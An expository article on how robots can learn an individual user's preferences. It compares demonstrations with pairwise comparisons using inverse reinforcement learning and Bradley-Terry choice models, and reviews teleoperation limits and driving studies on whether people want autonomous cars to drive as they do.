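# Demonstrations or comparisons: how a robot can learn what one person wants when that person cannot show it or does not act it out

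## Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

Personalising a robot means fitting its behaviour to one user as well as completing the task. A self-driving car joining a motorway, for example, can speed up to enter a short gap or wait for a longer one. Both merges can be safe and both get the car onto the motorway, so which is better depends on the person in the car.

Carmakers already sell a crude form of this. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page in Tesla's Model S owner's manual, lists five speed profiles. They range from "Sloth", which keeps the car under the speed limit, to "Mad Max", which is the fastest and changes lanes frequently. The car stores the choice with the driver's profile. Speed and lane changes increase together across these presets, so a person who likes to drive fast and stay in lane has no suitable setting. Learning methods try to estimate how much a particular person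 cares about each aspect of the motion.

Researchers mostly base such an estimate on two kinds of evidence, demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, the user produces the motion by driving, by remote control or by moving the robot by hand. In a comparison, the user says which of two or more robot motions they prefer. Both are only evidence of the user's preference, meaning what the user wants from the robot, and treating them as the preference itself causes a good deal of trouble.

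### Trajectories, features and weights

Cars, drones and robot arms are dynamical robots: the next state depends on the present state and the controls, so only some motions are physically possible. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, write this as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

where x is the state (for a car, its position, heading and speed), u is the control (steering, throttle, brake) and f stands for the physics. A trajectory, written ξ, is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of the robot. It is feasible if every step obeys f.

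A wheel that does not slip, for example, cannot move sideways, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. It can still reach any position and heading, but only by rolling and turning. A car therefore cannot slide straight across into the next lane. When driving or steering by remote control, a user supplies controls from moment to moment, and the robot's physics determines the trajectory that results, which may not be the one the user had in mind.

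Features are measured properties of a trajectory, such as speed or distance to a person. Together they form a list of numbers, Φ(ξ). A reward function turns the list into one score that stands for what the user wants. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The features are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights w. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number does not change any ranking, so Biyik, Anari and Sadigh only consider weight vectors of length at most 1. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores simulated rides in this way, adding up three driving penalties over each ride and learning each passenger's weights on them.

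The linear form accounts for a wish only if someone thought to measure it. Some methods therefore train a reward model on the robot's states instead of weighting a hand-written list. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes this approach and notes that with any learned reward, the robot still needs a policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions from what it observes. Finding a policy that earns a high reward is a separate job, and on real robots it can be harder than learning the reward. PPO, a standard algorithm for finding a policy, needs too many trials to be practical on real robots.

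### One user, two merges

Suppose we score the motorway merge on two features, progress and gap to other cars, where higher is better for both. A brisk merge scores (1.0, 0.2) and a gentle one (0.2, 1.0). When driving, the user acts on the weights (0.8, 0.6), which favour progress, but as a passenger the same user wants the car to use (0.6, 0.8), which favour the gap.

| Merge | Progress | Gap to other cars | Reward under driving weights (0.8, 0.6) | Reward under passenger weights (0.6, 0.8) |
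|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gentle | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The brisk merge earns 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.92 under the driving weights, and the gentle one earns 0.76. Under the passenger weights the figures swap. Both sets of weights value both features and differ by only 0.2 on each, so a modest change in the person's tastes is enough to reverse which merge scores higher.

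### Copying the actions or inferring the reward

A robot can learn from demonstrations in two different ways. Behaviour cloning copies them by training a policy to take the action the person took in each state, and it uses no reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the demonstrations, assuming that they roughly maximise it. The robot then finds its own way to earn a high reward.

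Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. Behaviour cloning may teach it to turn right at a certain junction, but it can fail at a junction the expert never visited. IRL may teach it that good routes have higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which is useful on any street. Gammelli and colleagues call both methods "imitation learning", while *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses the term only for copying without a reward, as distinct from IRL. According to that paper, copying takes fewer resources and is often good enough to reproduce an expert's actions under unchanged conditions. Copying is limited, however, in predicting what the person would do under different conditions. Personalisation constantly requires such predictions, since a user's merging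 preferences have to carry over to traffic the user has never driven through.

IRL is ambiguous because many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A reward with every weight set to zero fits any demonstration, because it makes every trajectory equally good. Practical methods add a criterion for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring the reward that requires the fewest assumptions beyond what the demonstrations support.

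The ambiguity is a familiar technical problem. Better mathematics does not solve a second problem, which is that a person's behaviour may differ from what they want the robot to do. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures success by how closely the robot's trajectories resemble the expert's and how closely the recovered reward parameters match the true ones. Both measures take the expert's behaviour as the target, so neither would reveal that a user drives one way but wants something else from the car.

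Some researchers define personalisation by the same target. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026), a benchmark, scores a car on how well it matches its own user's driving style. By that score, the car in the example should merge briskly, whether or not its owner likes riding that way. In an accompanying study of 50 people, 76% on one route and 72% on another preferred the proposed method to a baseline. This is some evidence that people like the result, but they might have liked a different style more.

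### The same choice rule over different sets

To infer weights from behaviour, a method needs a model of how weights produce behaviour. People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual model makes better options more probable without making them certain. Suppose a person chooses from a set C of trajectories. The Boltzmann model gives each option the probability

P(ξ | w, C) = exp(β w·Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(β w·Φ(ξ′)), with the sum running over every ξ′ in C.

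The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks higher-reward options. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes, the person chooses completely at random when β = 0 and always takes the best option as β grows without limit. In the merging example, the two rewards differ by 0.16. If those are the only two merges available, the user picks the better one 54% of the time at β = 1, 83% at β = 10 and 99% at β = 30. The example uses β = 10, so the user merges briskly 83% of the time when driving.

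For comparisons, researchers normally use the Bradley-Terry model, which has its own history. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each item i has a positive strength πᵢ, and i beats j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). Put exp(βR) in place of the strength and the formula becomes

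P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = exp(βR(ξ₁)) / [exp(βR(ξ₁)) + exp(βR(ξ₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(ξ₁) − R(ξ₂)])).

This is the Boltzmann model with only two trajectories in C. So when the passenger in the example is shown both merges, the model predicts that they pick the gentle one 83% of the time. The same calculation predicts that they merge briskly when they drive.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) builds a general scheme on this, in which the rule stays the same and only the set of options, C, changes. In a demonstration, the person chooses from all the trajectories they could have shown, which in practice means all feasible ones, while in a comparison they choose from the few on the screen.

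Under this rule, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available, a property that goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. For example, a middling merge at (0.6, 0.6) earns 0.84 under either set of weights. If the driver can choose it too, she merges briskly 61% of the time, takes the middling merge 27% of the time and the gentle one 12%. The odds of brisk against gentle are still about five to one. Real people may not behave this way, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points to other models of noisy choice that are just as plausible. For pairs of options, the exact curve seems to matter little. Hamilton and colleagues report that the main rival, the Thurstone–Mosteller model, usually gives very similar results once fitted to data.

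The set C matters much more. In a comparison, C is known because the robot showed it to the person, but in a demonstration it is implicit, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a method can get it wrong.

Given a choice rule, the robot can learn by applying Bayes' theorem. It holds a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible weights, and each choice it observes shifts the belief towards the weights that made that choice likely. If the belief starts evenly split between (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), one brisk merge by the user moves it to 83% on the driving weights. If the robot had instead asked for a comparison and the passenger had picked the gentle merge, the belief would be 83% on the passenger weights.

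If the user never errs, preferring the gentle merge to the brisk one means that w · (−0.8, 0.8) is positive, so the weight on the gap exceeds the weight on progress. Geometrically, this answer divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. A demonstration usually rules out more, because it has to be better than every alternative in a large set. That makes demonstrations attractive, provided the person could choose from that set and chose by the weights that matter. Preference-based learning, which infers a reward function or a policy from comparisons, gains less information from each answer, so the robot has to choose its questions with some care.

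### Two ways a demonstration can fail

Sometimes the user cannot give a demonstration. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed comparisons partly for this reason. Their examples are the motion of a many-jointed robot arm and an aggressive driving manoeuvre. They add that asking for scores is not an easy alternative, because people also find it hard to say how much numerical reward a motion deserves.

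A user who cannot demonstrate what they want will often demonstrate something else, and the method will treat it as a choice. This is worse than having no demonstration. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, describe a person steering an assistive arm by joystick to carry a cup of coffee, who can do no better than spill three quarters of it. IRL methods usually take C to be every feasible trajectory, including those that spill nothing, so the demonstration looks like evidence that the person wants to spill the coffee. The same can happen in the merge example if a user with the passenger weights operates the car remotely and lacks the skill to merge gently. They can only merge briskly, so their demonstration carries no information about the weights. A method that counts both merges as available will still raise the probability of the driving weights from 50% to 83%.

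Jonnavittula and Losey make simplifying assumptions, including that the person always picks the best option they can achieve. They prove that a robot that overestimates what the person can do will, at worst, become fully confident in the wrong reward, while one that underestimates it will at worst learn nothing. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) finds that the most extreme errors about which options the person could choose from push the robot's estimate towards the opposite of the true reward.

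The other failure can occur even when the person is able to demonstrate what they want. The user in the merging example can drive both merges well and mostly drives the brisk one, but wants the car to drive the gentle one. This is a mismatch, a systematic difference between the reward that explains a person's demonstrations and the reward that describes what they want from the robot. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, attribute such mismatches to habits and cognitive biases, and cite a driving study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to be more timid than they are themselves. A mismatch is harder to notice than a spilled cup because the choice rule can describe the user's driving exactly, with the right set and the right β. IRL will then correctly recover the weights that explain the driving, (0.8, 0.6), but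 these are not the weights the user wants the car to use.

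## Why a user often cannot demonstrate the motion

Four obstacles can keep a person from showing a robot the motion they want:

- The input device controls fewer dimensions than the robot has.
- The motion is too fast, unstable or dangerous for a person to steer.
- The user lacks the skill or the bodily ability.
- The user can demonstrate the motion, but only in a few settings, which say little about the reward elsewhere.

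Limited devices, fast motions and unskilled users all harm IRL in the same way as in the coffee example, because the method assumes the user had options that they did not have.

### Why IRL treats a clumsy motion as a choice

In a simplified version of Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee cup example, the arm can make only three motions, which spill none, three quarters or all of the coffee. The robot considers two possible rewards. The "upright" reward is the fraction of coffee left in the cup (1, 0.25 and 0 for the three motions), and the "spill" reward is the fraction lost (0, 0.75 and 1). The user wants the cup upright but cannot make the motion that spills nothing, so they demonstrate the one that spills three quarters.

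IRL computes how probable this demonstration is under each reward. The table gives the results at β = 10, starting from an even belief.

| Motions assumed available | Probability of the demonstration under "upright" | Probability under "spill" | Belief in "upright" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.06% | 7.6% | 1% |
| Only the two that spill | 92% | 7.6% | 92% |

If the clean motion is in the set, a person who wanted the cup upright would almost certainly have chosen it, so the robot becomes 99% sure that the user wants to spill coffee. Without the clean motion, the robot reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same demonstration and choice rule.

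A robot could try to learn what the user can do by watching for longer, but this is slow because someone trying to teach well rarely shows their worse options. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user who can either tilt the cup or turn it completely over. At β = 5, the chance that this user turns it over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their method instead compares the demonstration with motions that are similar or easier to produce, such as noisy copies and versions with fewer joystick commands. A clumsy carry usually spills less than these motions do, so it counts as evidence that the user wants the cup upright.

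### Fewer controls than joints

An arm with seven joints has seven degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, while a joystick typically has two or three. The usual solution is mode switching, where the joystick moves the robot's hand in one mode and turns it in another. In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 11 people use a three-dimensional joystick and a seven-joint arm to move a banana, pour cereal and open a cabinet. With standard mode switching, the average trial took 111.9 seconds, with 52.7 pauses and 11.1 mode switches. A better mapping from joystick to arm reduced this to 76.8 seconds, 31.2 pauses and 7.4 switches, but the motion was still halting. On a different task, *In Time and Space* (2023) reports an average of 19.55 switches with conventional control and about half as many with controls that adapt to the situation.

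People opening a door move and turn the wrist at the same time. Standard mode switching does not allow this, so the user makes separate moves and turns. If smoothness and time are both features of the reward, IRL infers that the user cares little about either, because it counts among the options the smooth, quick motions with which the arm could open the door.

Jonnavittula and Losey tested this with ten students, a two-dimensional joystick and a seven-joint arm. In one task, the students had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate around the obstacle, but the students could control only the position of its hand. Standard IRL learned to reproduce their flawed motions, while the method that used similar and simpler alternatives came closer to the intended reward. The researchers built these limits into the tasks, so the study shows how limited controls affect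 learning, but not how often users face such limits.

### Motions too fast or unstable to steer

In *Static Is Not Enough*, Zhou, Hou and Baraka (2026) asked 25 people to control a robot arm with two devices. One was a virtual reality (VR) controller, which makes the arm follow the user's hand. The other was a SpaceMouse, a small knob that sets the arm's speed when the user pushes or twists it. Success rates with the two devices did not differ significantly on two slow tasks. The third task was flipping an object in a pan, which takes a sudden turn of the wrist. On that task, 31.2% of attempts succeeded with the VR controller and none succeeded with the SpaceMouse.

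The SpaceMouse smooths a sudden push into an even motion, so the flick never reaches the arm. With the VR controller, by contrast, some users passed on so much momentum that the robot hit its speed limit. Everyone used the VR controller first, so tiredness may have lowered the SpaceMouse results, or practice may have raised them.

Guiding the arm by hand does not solve the problem. *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021) describes a trial in which ten people had to guide an arm quickly through a picking motion, and concludes that non-experts are either unable to give fast demonstrations or uncomfortable doing so.

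Unstable systems are also hard to control because they need corrections faster than a person can react. Jonnavittula and Losey simulated this by limiting how often a simulated user could change the input while balancing a pole. Standard IRL became more confident than the demonstrations justified.

In all these cases people demonstrate slow motions because those are the ones they can produce, so IRL underestimates how much the user values speed. Keeping only successful demonstrations can make the error worse, since a failed attempt at a fast motion may be the only sign that the user wanted one.

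### Skill and bodily ability

*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026) measured the skill gap between novices and experts who used a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. After practising for at least ten minutes and until they had succeeded 20 times, six novices succeeded in 53.3% of trials, compared with 90.0% for four experts who used the same display. The groups were small, and the novices varied a great deal. Another six novices saw only dots at the hand's joints and fingertips, with the thumb and index finger highlighted, and succeeded in 73.5% of trials. So some of the apparent lack of skill is due to the display.

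Even a successful demonstration can be clumsy. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that successful remote-controlled attempts at meshing gears often included large corrections, abrupt recoveries and accidental contacts. People who give such demonstrations usually know what they are trying to do. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), Vanc, Behrens and colleagues had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks and then replayed the recordings. Most failures came from errors such as slipped grasps and poor alignment, and few came from misunderstanding the goal.

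How much this harms IRL depends on the kind of error. Random errors call for a lower β, which makes the robot learn more slowly. In the merging example, a surplus of ten brisk merges at β = 1 shifts the belief only as far as a single one does at β = 10. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) reports that novices typically move more slowly and less steadily than experts. Such systematic errors are worse than random ones because they mostly point the same way and so do not average out over many demonstrations. Lowering β only makes the robot reach the wrong conclusion more slowly.

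Some users also lack the necessary movement or strength. The man with quadriplegia in *Independence in the Home* (2023) steers a mobile robot with his head and can command only some of its actuators at a time. Guiding a robot arm by hand takes strength and physical access to the robot.

Experts may struggle too. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) states that robots with many degrees of freedom are hard even for experts to demonstrate on, and *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) says much the same of robot arms. Both papers cite earlier work for this and do not measure it. In the study by Yamaguchi and colleagues, experts failed one trial in ten, which suggests that training removes most of the difficulty on some tasks.

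### One scene, several rewards

A perfect demonstration can still leave the reward undetermined. In the merging example, the progress and gap scores of the brisk, middling and gentle merges always add up to 1.2, so for a merge with progress p the reward is

w₁p + w₂(1.2 − p) = (w₁ − w₂)p + 1.2w₂

The last term is the same for every merge and cancels out of the choice rule, so demonstrations in this scene depend only on the difference between the two weights. A driver with weights (0.8, 0.6) and a driver with weights (0.2, 0), who does not care about the gap, are equally likely to merge briskly, so no number of demonstrations in this scene can tell them apart.

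The difference matters once the traffic changes. Suppose that in lighter traffic a hurried merge scores (0.9, 0.1) and a patient one (0.7, 0.9). The weights (0.8, 0.6) give the patient merge the higher total, 1.10 to 0.78, while (0.2, 0) give the hurried one the higher total, 0.18 to 0.14. A robot that picked the wrong reward of the two would have made no visible mistake in the original scene.

A feature that never varies in a scene causes the same problem. If there is no lorry nearby, the demonstrations do not show how far the user likes to stay from lorries. In the extreme case, the user has only one option, and Jonnavittula and Losey prove that every reward then explains the demonstration equally well.

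The remedy is to demonstrate in varied scenes, but Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, argue that people find it hard to devise an informative set of scenes and that physical ones can cost too much to set up, though they do not measure the cost. Vanc and colleagues give some idea of the time involved. Their users gave a new demonstration whenever a change, such as moving a peg, made the old one unsuitable. Demonstrating all seven variants across the three tasks once took about five minutes by joystick and a little over two by hand guiding. IRL might need fewer demonstrations because it does not simply replay recordings, but it would need scenes in which the candidate rewards lead to different behavior. For a car, that could mean waiting for a particular kind of traffic, or creating it.

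### How the input device shapes the motion

*How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) models a recorded action as the person's intended action altered by the input device. Joystick-style controllers, for example, make it easy to move in straight lines. A user might therefore demonstrate a straight path by joystick and a curved one by hand, and IRL would infer two different rewards for the same person.

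The table shows success rates from three studies that compare devices. Rates can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the tasks differ and Vanc and colleagues counted successful replays instead of live attempts. In *GELLO*, Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2023) tested leader arms, small copies of the robot's arms that the user moves by hand while the robot follows. Their 12 participants had no professional training and practised for five minutes with each device.

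| Study and task | Hand guiding | Leader arms | VR controller | Joystick or SpaceMouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanc and colleagues, picking a peg | 88% | – | – | 99% |
| Vanc and colleagues, touching a point with a probe | 83% | – | – | 80% |
| Vanc and colleagues, wrapping a cable | 58% | – | – | 53% |
| Wu and colleagues, average of five two-arm tasks | – | 92% | 72% | 63% |
| Zhou and colleagues, flipping an object in a pan | – | – | 31% | 0% |

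The best device for demonstrating a motion depends on the task. *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) found a VR controller better for pushing buttons and a 3D mouse better for turning knobs. Li and colleagues trained policies on one person's demonstrations and got the best results from hand guiding on two of three tasks. Hand guiding did poorly at pressing a sanitiser dispenser because replaying the recorded positions did not reproduce the force.

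These figures measure whether the robot completed the task, not whether it moved as the user wished. A joystick user who picks up the peg in 99% of replays may still have wanted a smoother or faster motion.

Keyframes avoid some of the clumsiness because the user records only a few separate poses and the robot connects them. *Towards Online Learning from Corrective Demonstrations* (2018) cites earlier work in which novices taught tasks more successfully, and with less noise, using keyframes than using full trajectories. Keyframes leave out the user's hesitation between poses, but they also leave out any evidence of how fast the user wanted the robot to move or what path they wanted between poses, which may be what matters for personalisation.

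Another option is to let people do the task with their own hands. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer*, Shi, Wen and colleagues (2026) turned videos of people doing 11 tasks into robot motions. Ten raters compared clips of these motions with clips of motions that people had produced by controlling the robot remotely with VR controllers. The raters didn't know which was which. They preferred the motions from video in 69.68% of comparisons, or 80.4% with ties left out. All the clips showed successful attempts, so the raters were responding to differences that a success rate doesn't measure.

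The result fits the idea that remote control degrades a motion, but the raters may have preferred the video motions because the video method smooths the hand's path and uses a motion planner to connect the parts of the task. Policies trained on the two kinds of data also performed about equally well, with 386 successes in 660 trials for video and 376 for remote control. And the raters judged whether a motion was reasonable, stable and suitable as training data, so their ratings don't show whether they would want their own robot to move that way.

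### Cheap equipment and large datasets

Demonstrations are much easier to collect than they used to be, which weakens the case against them. Wu and colleagues built their leader arms for under $300 each, while using a second robot arm as the controller costs about $30,000. *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025) notes that other roboticists have since contributed designs for more robots. A leader arm has the same joints as the robot, so the user can control each one, and a 92% success rate after five minutes of practice suggests that many people can learn to use one quickly. The argument for demonstrations is largely right for an able-bodied user with a slow tabletop task and a suitable leader arm.

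The tasks in that study, which included folding a towel and plugging in a USB cable, did not require fast motion, so the study is weaker evidence about tasks that do. A leader arm is of little use to someone who cannot move it, and owning one does not provide the varied scenes that IRL needs.

Large robot datasets exist, such as BridgeData V2, which has over 60,000 trajectories, though *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* points out that some are suboptimal. Video of people is far more plentiful. According to *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body* (2026), developers use it mostly for pretraining, the broad first stage of training, because a robot's body determines which human motions it can carry out. Systems that transfer individual demonstrations to a robot drop those the robot cannot use.

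These datasets contain little about what any particular user wants, because the people who record them are usually carrying out tasks that someone else has set. Wu and colleagues mention one collection effort that took a team of researchers 17 months. RoboTurk, another large project, crowd-sourced its demonstrations, which brought in more people but also inconsistent demonstrations from novices. The operators in both projects were not showing how they would like their own robots to behave.

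Researchers also have good reasons to remove individual differences from the data. Li and colleagues used a single demonstrator to train their policies, partly to keep differences in style from affecting the comparison, and left non-experts' demonstrations out of their analysis of data quality because they were too noisy and varied. More generally, Yamaguchi and colleagues describe how developers discard low-quality demonstrations to improve the resulting policy. This makes sense when the aim is a robot that can do the task, but to personalise its behaviour, the robot needs some of the variation between people.

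Pooling the data hides this information even when nobody discards anything. Suppose half the merges in a dataset come from drivers with weights (0.8, 0.6) and half from drivers with weights (0.6, 0.8). Brisk and gentle merges are then equally common, and the single reward that best explains them weights progress and gap equally. It scores both merges the same, although every driver has a clear preference. A car can still learn from such data how to perform both merges well, and its passenger then only has to say which one they prefer.

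## People who do not want the robot to act as they do

A user who can demonstrate a motion may still want the robot to move differently. Research on self-driving cars often assumes otherwise. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that people expect an automated car to drive much as they do, although its method also lets the user adjust the style. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) observes that most work on personalised cruise control checks how closely the system copies a person's manual driving, rather than whether that person is more satisfied with it.

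Nearly all the evidence on whether people want a robot to act as they do comes from studies of driving. Most of it suggests that people want a car to drive more cautiously than they do. But the difference is often small, some studies find that people prefer their own style, and a comparison on a public motorway found no difference.

### An experiment with disguised driving

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested the assumption directly with 15 students. In the first session, each student drove a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen along a 9.6-mile track. They returned on a later date as passengers, and the simulated car drove them through some of the same situations in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. In this study, a defensive driver leaves larger gaps, brakes earlier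 and turns more slowly than an aggressive one.

The students did not know that their own driving was among the four. In pilot runs, some people had recognised theirs from quirks of the simulator, such as a stop they had made because the brake was too tight. Basu and colleagues therefore kept the route and the traffic conditions but changed the scenery and the look of the other cars. They also changed the order of the tasks, smoothed out some of the sideways wobble and never used the phrase "driving style" with the students.

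For each of four test tasks, the students rated every style for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The style with the highest rating for everyday use counted as preferred. To compare styles, the researchers gave each a defensiveness score, which averaged features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns.

Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Over all four tasks, the preferred styles were more defensive than the students' own (p = 0.0121). When the tasks were analyzed separately, the difference was significant for only two of them, changing lanes around a slow car while another approached fast from behind, and stopping at a light and then turning left. It was not significant for a right turn on green.

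On the remaining task, the car in front slowed down and the student's car had to change lanes and merge back. Here the students preferred styles that were on average more aggressive than their own, probably because of the options they were given. The "defensive" car scored only −0.22 on this task, compared with 1.33 on the other lane change, and several students had left more room than it did. If a student's own style was already the most cautious of the four, every other option was more aggressive. Still, some students did find their own driving too timid. While riding in a replay of their own driving, one said that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have".

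The two tasks with significant results have the opposite problem, because the defensive car was far more cautious than nearly all the students. Students who wanted slightly more caution than in their own driving may have had to accept much more. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the students wanted extra caution than it is of how much they wanted.

### Preferring what they took for their own style

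The students also rated how similar each style was to their own. On each task, between 80% and 93% of them preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs. The defensiveness of the style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs. But they were often wrong about which style was theirs. The defensiveness of the style they picked as their own had a correlation of only 0.40 with that of their real style, and on each task between 46% and 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving. This was somewhat better than guessing among the four styles, which would fail 75% of the time.

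Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the correlation does not show which comes first. A student might like a ride because it seems familiar, or might enjoy it and assume that they drive that sensibly themselves. The students gave both ratings in the same interview, so one could easily have influenced the other. Either way, a car that copied a student's real driving would often not have driven the way the student wanted.

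Several features of the experiment weaken its conclusions. Most participants were between 18 and 24, and those with a year or less of driving experience could not use the simulator properly. The simulator did not move, so a passenger could not feel hard braking or a fast turn. The overall p-value overstates the evidence. The test pooled about 60 choices from 15 people, and one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than one choice from each of 60 people. The test also counted a participant's choice more than once if styles tied for the top rating.

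### Later evidence for a more cautious car

A simulator that moves gives passengers some of the missing sensations. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, used one to study steering on a winding country road. Thirty-two people completed the study, and ten others dropped out with motion sickness. The participants steered while the computer controlled the speed, and the researchers secretly recorded them. The car then drove them along the same road in four ways:

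| Steering style | Average comfort (maximum 10) |
|---|---|
| Passive: gentle in bends, moves over for oncoming lorries | 8.4 |
| Always in the middle of the lane | 7.9 |
| Replay of the participant's own steering | 7.1 |
| Sporty: cuts corners, allows stronger acceleration | 5.8 |

Only 18% of the participants clearly recognised the replay as their own driving, and 23% saw no resemblance. This agrees with what Basu and colleagues found, and these participants were older on average. The low score for the replay is harder to interpret, because a replay includes every wobble of a person steering an unfamiliar machine, while a computer produced the other three styles. Part of the difference in scores may therefore come from clumsiness, like that of the joystick users in the coffee example, rather than from the style the person was aiming for.

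Two simulator studies avoid this difficulty by letting people adjust the car instead of choosing among recordings. Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues (2025), in *From Manual to Automated Driving*, had 28 people drive behind another vehicle and then set the gap they wanted cruise control to keep. They generally set a larger gap than they had kept themselves, though this depended on their driving style. In Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 14 people drove on a motorway and then tuned an automated car on a touchscreen. Their settings made the car drive more slowly and smoothly than they had, closer to the middle of the lane and farther behind the vehicle ahead.

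Shah and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. Some of the differences may not reflect participants' choices. The screen offered controls for overtaking distance, sideways acceleration and the timing of lane changes, but a computer may well hold a lane more steadily than a person whatever the settings. The larger gaps are more convincing, because both groups of participants could directly adjust a similar quantity.

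Surveys reach more people but rely on what people say about themselves. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) reports a survey of 352 people, who answered 46 questions about how they drive and how they expect a self-driving car to behave. Most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, but people who trusted the technology at least somewhat wanted a car that drove as they did.

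Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, put numbers on a similar pattern. They asked 103 people to read short scenarios and state how fast they would drive and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On motorways the averages were 117.8 km/h for themselves and 114.4 km/h for the car. The gap shrank as trust in automated cars rose. On a trust scale from 1 to 5, their fitted line is

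preferred car speed − own speed = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust (in km/h)

so it predicts that people with the lowest trust want the car to go 7.8 km/h slower than they would, while those with the highest trust want almost exactly their own speed. Trust accounts for only about 15% of the variation between people, and none of the participants was actually riding in a car.

The surveys also compare the style people want with the style they believe they have. If the students in the disguised-driving experiment are typical, people are often wrong about their own style and believe it is close to the one they want. A survey could then find a gap of 3 km/h where recordings of the same people driving would show a larger one.

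### Evidence that people want their own style

Delmas and colleagues expected to find no gap, because they read the earlier literature as mostly favouring a car that copies its owner. They cite, among other studies, a 2016 experiment by Griesche and colleagues in which passengers in a car on a two-lane motorway preferred their own style of overtaking to artificial alternatives. The preference was stronger when another vehicle was approaching in the left lane at 160 km/h.

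Other studies in this group are less clear. Delmas and colleagues cite work by Ma and Zhang (2021) as evidence that people want a car to copy their own driving style. But Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, describe the same work as finding that defensive drivers preferred a defensive car while aggressive drivers had no clear preference. Defensive drivers would choose a defensive car whether people wanted their own style or everyone wanted caution, so only the preferences of aggressive drivers can distinguish the two explanations. Most samples include few such drivers.

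Vasile and colleagues studied this question on a real German motorway with 42 Mercedes-Benz employees who did not work on driver assistance. The participants drove normally on the way out, and on the way back the researchers asked them to drive as they would want an automated car to drive. The researchers scored each drive from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), using top speed, distance to the vehicle ahead and time spent over the speed limit. The average was 0.38 for normal driving and 0.36 for the desired style. This difference was not significant, and it was small compared with the differences between people.

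This is the best evidence here against a general mismatch, but it depends on people being able to show the style they want. Basu and colleagues doubt that they can, arguing that people can show how they drive but not how they would like a car to drive them. Someone who does not know how they drive has no obvious way to drive a little more cautiously than usual. Traffic also differed between the outward and return journeys, which could have hidden a small change.

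In a second part of the study, the participants rode as passengers along the same route in a defensive car, which scored about 0.18. A safety driver sat at the wheel and sometimes took over. On a scale from −3 to 3, the 23 people who drove in a similar way rated the car's comfort at 2.26 on average, while the 19 who drove more aggressively gave it 1.83. This is weak evidence that people prefer a familiar style, because comfort was barely correlated with the difference in style (0.09) and aggressive drivers may simply be harder to please. In the study by Haselberger and colleagues, people who scored high on angry driving gave lower comfort ratings whichever way the car drove. Of the 42 motorway participants, 26 named the defensive car's style as one they would want.

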